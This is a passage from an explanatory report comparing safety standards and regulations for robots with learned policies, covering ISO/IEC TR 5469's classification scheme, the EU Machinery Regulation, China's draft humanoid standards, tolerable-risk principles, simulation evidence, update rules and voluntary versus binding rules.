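ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems and protective devices working correctly. India has adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition came out in 2023, requires a safety case for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Carmakers can also use ISO/PAS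 8800, a 2024 ISO specification on AI in road vehicles.

### Six shared principles

The table compares eight documents on six principles. "Required" means anyone claiming to follow the document has to apply the principle. "Advised" means the document recommends the principle, and "silent" means the document doesn't address it. "Open" marks points in ISO 25785-1 that the committee could still change and has not made public.

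| Document | Safety judged for the whole system | Operating conditions stated | Hazards analysed first | Several kinds of evidence combined | No safety function rests on an unassured learned component | Operation monitored and changes controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Required, in Part 2 | Required | Required | Required | Required, in effect | Silent on monitoring |
| ISO 13482, new edition (draft) | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required, in effect | Silent on monitoring |
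| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Open | Required | Required | Open | Open | Open |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| UL 4600 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| EU automated-vehicle rules | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required, in effect | Required |
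| National Academies report | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised |

None of the documents contradicts any of the principles. Three of them support the fifth principle indirectly. ISO 10218 and the draft of ISO 13482 require safety functions to meet a set level of reliability, whatever technology performs them, and a maker can't show that an unassured network meets that level. The vehicle rules require evidence that the driving system as a whole poses no unreasonable risk.

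The eight documents are not fully independent, however, because some draw on earlier standards or on each other. The draft of ISO 13482 takes its risk assessment method from one general machinery standard and its functional safety approach from two others. TR 5469 adapts IEC 61508, the parent standard of functional safety, and the National Academies cite TR 5469. The agreement shows that safety engineers share a method, but it is weaker evidence that the method works for learned policies, because most of the method predates such policies.

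Two makers could also comply with the same standard and sell robots with very different risks. UL 4600, for example, requires a complete safety case but sets no maximum injury rate and no pass mark for road tests.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI in safety functions

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by how closely the AI is involved in a safety function and how well engineers can assure the technology. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition sets out six usage levels. The warehouse examples are illustrations.

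| Level | Use of AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make automatic decisions | A network that detects people and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network that tells a technician the scanner lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can make automatic decisions | An AI tool that helps to write the braking program |
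| B2 | Used only to develop a safety function without automatic decisions | An AI tool that helps to write the lens check |
| C | Outside the safety function but with an indirect effect on it | A policy that affects how often the brakes have to intervene |
| D | Outside the safety function, and isolated so that it has no effect | A network that sorts orders on a separate computer |

There are three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component under existing functional-safety standards. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand would normally be Class I. A Class II component can't fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods to compensate. For Class III, nobody knew of suitable methods when the report came out. One product can contain components of several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural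 network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

Existing standards are enough for Class I components at every level, and for components of any class at level D. At the other levels, Class II components need extra requirements and Class III components have no accepted route. Level D is also the only level at which a network may keep learning during operation.

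Whether the warehouse policy belongs at level C or D depends on the guard. If a scanner and brakes are reliable enough even when the policy constantly drives at people, changing the policy doesn't affect how reliable they need to be, and the maker has a reasonable argument for level D. The argument is harder to make with a learned person detector, because a more dangerous policy needs a more accurate detector. The policy then affects the safety function and belongs at level C. If the policy also counts as Class III, the only option TR 5469 offers its maker is to isolate the policy better.

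For Class II components, the extra work starts from the hazard analysis. If one hazard is a worker crouching in the aisle, engineers check that the data include crouching workers, cover reasonable variations such as dark clothing or a pallet in front, and contain enough varied examples. They also check that the network's output stays stable when the scene changes in ways that shouldn't matter. AMLAS calls for similar evidence about data.

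TR 5469 emphasizes designing a system that tolerates a network's failure more than improving the network alone. The options include a conventional backup controller, limits on what the network can command, and several different networks that check each other. If the limits are so strict that the network constantly runs into them, it ends up behaving like the limiter, and the maker loses the benefit of having a network.

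The scheme is weakest at the boundary between Class II and Class III. A component is in Class II if engineers can find methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, but whether they can is usually what is in dispute. A manufacturer with a large test set may say it has found such methods, and an assessor may disagree because they doubt that the test set represents the warehouse.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains only advice. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The third part of TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

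### The Machinery Regulation and self-evolving components

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, and Le Fil Robotique reports that changes to the EU AI Act's timetable don't delay it.

Under the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, makers of most machines can assess their own compliance, but an independent body must assess six categories. These include vehicle lifts, cartridge-powered fixing tools, safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in.

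The regulation also sets design requirements for self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards the maker can foresee arising as the machine's behaviour evolves. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and someone must be able to correct the machine at any time. Safety software must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year in case an authority asks for them. None of these requirements sets a maximum rate at which a person detector may miss people.

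It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance company, argues in a blog post that it does, because training is a form of evolution and makes the network's behaviour hard to predict, even if the network later stops learning. On that reading, most machine-learning safety components need independent assessment. On the narrower reading, a network with frozen parameters doesn't evolve, because its response to a given image stays the same.

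The narrower reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. Oddly, though, it would mean that an independent body would have to assess a cartridge-powered nail gun but not a frozen network that controls whether a 300-kilogram robot stops for a worker. The broader reading fits the danger better, since a frozen network can fail to detect a person just as easily as one that is still learning.

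Under either reading, the category covers only components that ensure a safety function. The maker of the warehouse robot can keep the learned policy out of this category by relying on a scanner and brakes for safety. If the maker replaces the scanner with cameras and a person-detecting network, it should plan for an independent assessment.

### China's humanoid standards

China is writing standards for humanoid robots. In August 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover capability tests, identification codes for individual robots, applications and safety governance. China has developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world total, and the government wants to be able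 to deploy humanoids on the scale of ten thousand units.

On 2 December the ministry went further and proposed nine mandatory national standards, with comments open from 3 to 9 December (MIIT, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). Three of the nine cover electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026).

The ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot and to ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would also limit emotional companionship and give every robot a unique code that nobody can alter. The code could help investigators link an injury to a particular machine, and to the policy it was running if the maker keeps records. But as 周 and 张 describe it, the standard would set no limit on how often a learned policy may injure someone. The nine proposals are only plans for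 standards, so makers don't have to comply with them yet.

### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies offer a reason why the agreement covers process more than thresholds. Their main finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them before safety-critical systems can benefit fully from machine learning. The two groups rarely work together. The committee thinks machine-learning researchers seem ready to enter dangerous fields without examining all the risks, while safety engineers are sceptical of using AI models at all.

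Machine-learning researchers tend to look for general solutions that work in many environments. Safety engineers start from a particular use, list the possible harms and try to reduce each risk to a tolerable level. If a policy works in 50 kitchens it wasn't trained in, a researcher would consider it a success, but a safety engineer would want to know which kitchens it is claimed to work in.

Machine learning and functional safety even use the word "validation" differently. TR 5469 notes that in machine learning it means checking during training whether a model has converged. In functional safety, it means showing that the finished system is fit for use. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a policy had passed validation, and a safety engineer could take this to mean that it was ready to work near people.

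Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers can agree to list hazards and state operating conditions without sharing a unit of measurement, but they need a shared unit to agree on a threshold. The researchers usually measure errors per image or per trial, while the engineers measure dangerous failures per hour. For most robots, nobody has the figures needed to convert between the two.

Sárosi found that research on humanoids adapts safety standards more slowly than the technology advances, which gives some support to this explanation. But the cultural divide can't be the whole reason. Structural engineers share a culture and a theory, yet two of their authorities recommend yearly failure probabilities for ordinary flats that differ by a factor of nearly eight. Choosing a threshold also requires deciding how much harm to accept, which better communication between engineers won't settle.

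### How much risk is tolerable, and who decides

TR 5469 names several established principles for setting a tolerable level of risk but doesn't choose between them. These principles can lead to very different levels for the same warehouse.

- ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". The maker keeps reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines this with an upper limit for workers of about one death per 1,000 people per year.
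- GAMAB, from a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than the one it replaces. Here that might be forklift trucks and people carrying crates.
- MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, requires that a new technology add very little to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. Railway engineers usually take this to mean at most one death per 100,000 people per year.

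With 100 workers, the British upper limit corresponds to one death every ten years and the railway figure to one every 1,000 years. The gap is smaller in practice, because British employers must keep reducing the risk even below the limit. But a maker could still make a poor robot look acceptable by choosing the principle after seeing the test results.

Vehicle regulators have come closest to naming a threshold. The EU's rules give an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, and let manufacturers use another measure if they can justify it. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this figure from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, compared with roughly 18 million hours in Waymo's whole record. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead sets a standard of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This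 is easier for the public to understand, but applying it still requires measuring how safely such drivers drive.

People also disagree about who should set the limit on acceptable risk. A manufacturer can argue that it knows the machine best and that very strict limits would keep useful robots out of dangerous jobs. Workers can reply that they bear the injuries while the company receives the savings. The National Academies want engineers, companies, regulators and the public to discuss the limit together, since setting it too high endangers people and setting it too low can hold back innovation. That is a sensible procedure, but it doesn't determine who decides if they still disagree.

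### Whether a learned component may carry a safety function

TR 5469 acknowledges that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions. The case for a ban is that functional safety relies on removing design errors before use. Engineers do this by comparing a program with its specification, which a trained network lacks. Testing can't fully replace that comparison, because the tests that engineers design from a program's structure have no good equivalent for a network.

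Supporters of learned safety functions argue that some hazards have no conventional solution, for example when a robot that reaches into shelves has to recognise people. Banning a network there might remove a protection without replacing it. TR 5469 accepts learned safety functions in Class II components whose learning has ended, and the Machinery Regulation accepts them subject to an independent assessment.

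Neither side wants to rely on a network that nobody has assured, but they disagree about whether statistical evidence can count as assurance. TR 5469 is ambiguous about this. Its classification offers no suitable methods for Class III, yet a later section allows statistical results to form part of the justification for both Class II and Class III. According to that section, such results give a confidence interval instead of a firm upper limit on the error rate, and they hold only if the test data resemble real use.

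A statistical argument is at least possible for a person detector, since about 30,000 representative encounters without a miss could support the warehouse limit. Such an argument is much harder to make for a whole policy, so someone could reasonably accept a learned detector but not a learned policy as the only protection against the same hazard.

### How much simulation counts

Nobody disputes that makers should use simulation. The argument is over how many real trials it can replace.

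TR 5469 gives good reasons to rely heavily on simulation. Engineers can simulate scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a robot falling towards a child, and inject combinations of faults that are hard to produce in real hardware. They also know the true position of every simulated object. When they discover a new hazard, they can quickly add it to the test set, and they can rerun all the tests after each update.

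A simulator contains only what its makers put into it, so it can miss the hardware delays, chains of small effects and unlisted hazards that real tests reveal. TR 5469 therefore recommends assessing the simulator before trusting its results. The assessment covers whether the simulator suits the purpose, can reveal the relevant faults and has correct code, and how closely its results match real measurements. The EU's vehicle rules similarly require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible.

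One suggested check on realism is whether people can tell simulated scenes from real ones. This is weak evidence for a learned component, because a network can react to differences that people don't notice. The National Academies show a picture of a school bus that a network classified as an ostrich after a change too small for people to see. Paired real and simulated trials are a better test, although a few dozen can't rule out rare errors.

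None of these documents sets a ratio of simulated to real trials. TR 5469 leaves the maker to explain the simulator's design and the certifier to review it. This flexibility makes sense because a simulator may accurately predict how a robot brakes but poorly predict how an overfilled crate slips. It also means two certifiers could accept very different amounts of real testing for the same robot.

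### Whether an update needs a new case

In conventional software, engineers usually design the protections against different hazards not to interfere with each other, so they can change one part and test it separately. According to TR 5469, this fails for a trained network because extra training data meant to reduce one risk may weaken the network's protection against another. Engineers also can't test the influence of each group of data separately. Fine-tuning $\pi_{0.5}$ on a single task, for example, weakened its ability to find a moved object. By TR 5469's reasoning, every retrained policy needs a full reassessment.

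People who favour frequent updates can argue that delay is dangerous too, because workers remain exposed to a known fault in the old version while its replacement is tested for months. The National Academies describe a newer cycle in which developers keep improving a system after release, and they want systems to record unfamiliar situations so that developers can add them to the training data.

The Machinery Regulation takes a middle position with its concept of "substantial modification", which can be physical or digital. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that people who modify machines will therefore have to assess the risk.

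If a warehouse operator retrained the policy to lift heavier crates, and the robot then needed stronger brakes to stop in time, the operator would probably become the manufacturer in law unless the maker had planned for the change. The maker's monthly updates are planned, so they fall outside the definition, but the robot must still meet the regulation's requirements. If an independent body has approved a safety component, the maker must tell that body about changes that may affect compliance.

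These rules favour separating the guard from the policy, because when the policy changes, the maker can repeat only the parts of the safety case that depend on it, including the claim about dropped crates. Changing a learned person detector would take much more work.

### Voluntary standards and binding rules

Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, wants American policymakers to prefer voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks to binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique reports that she would build on current work at ISO and two American bodies, NIST and ASTM. Robots are changing quickly, and a rule based on today's designs could force makers to keep an inferior one. The engineers who build robots also know things about them that legislators don't. The same reasoning led the British nuclear regulator to adopt safety cases in 1965.

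Agility sells humanoids, so it has an interest in lighter regulation, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. A more serious problem is that a careless maker can ignore a voluntary standard, and workers and bystanders usually can't choose to avoid that maker's robots. China's proposed mandatory standards would apply to careless makers too, but if a standard specified the wrong test, every maker would have to use it.

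European law combines the two approaches. The Machinery Regulation sets broad safety requirements that makers must meet. Standards are voluntary, but authorities presume that a robot built to a standard the EU has formally recognised meets the requirements that standard covers. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 already includes an annex that matches its clauses to the regulation.

This arrangement depends on the standards being ready in time. Le Fil Robotique reports that the law is advancing faster than the technical standards that manufacturers need to demonstrate compliance, and that no recognised standard yet fully covers the safety of a walking humanoid. The same humanoid may fall under different standards on a production line and in a shop, so a buyer has to define the job before choosing one.

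If the standards are not ready by 20 January 2027, makers can still sell humanoids in Europe, but they will have to argue directly that each robot meets the law's broad requirements. An independent body will examine that argument only if the robot falls into one of the six listed categories, so a maker whose humanoid has no self-evolving safety component could generally approve its own argument.
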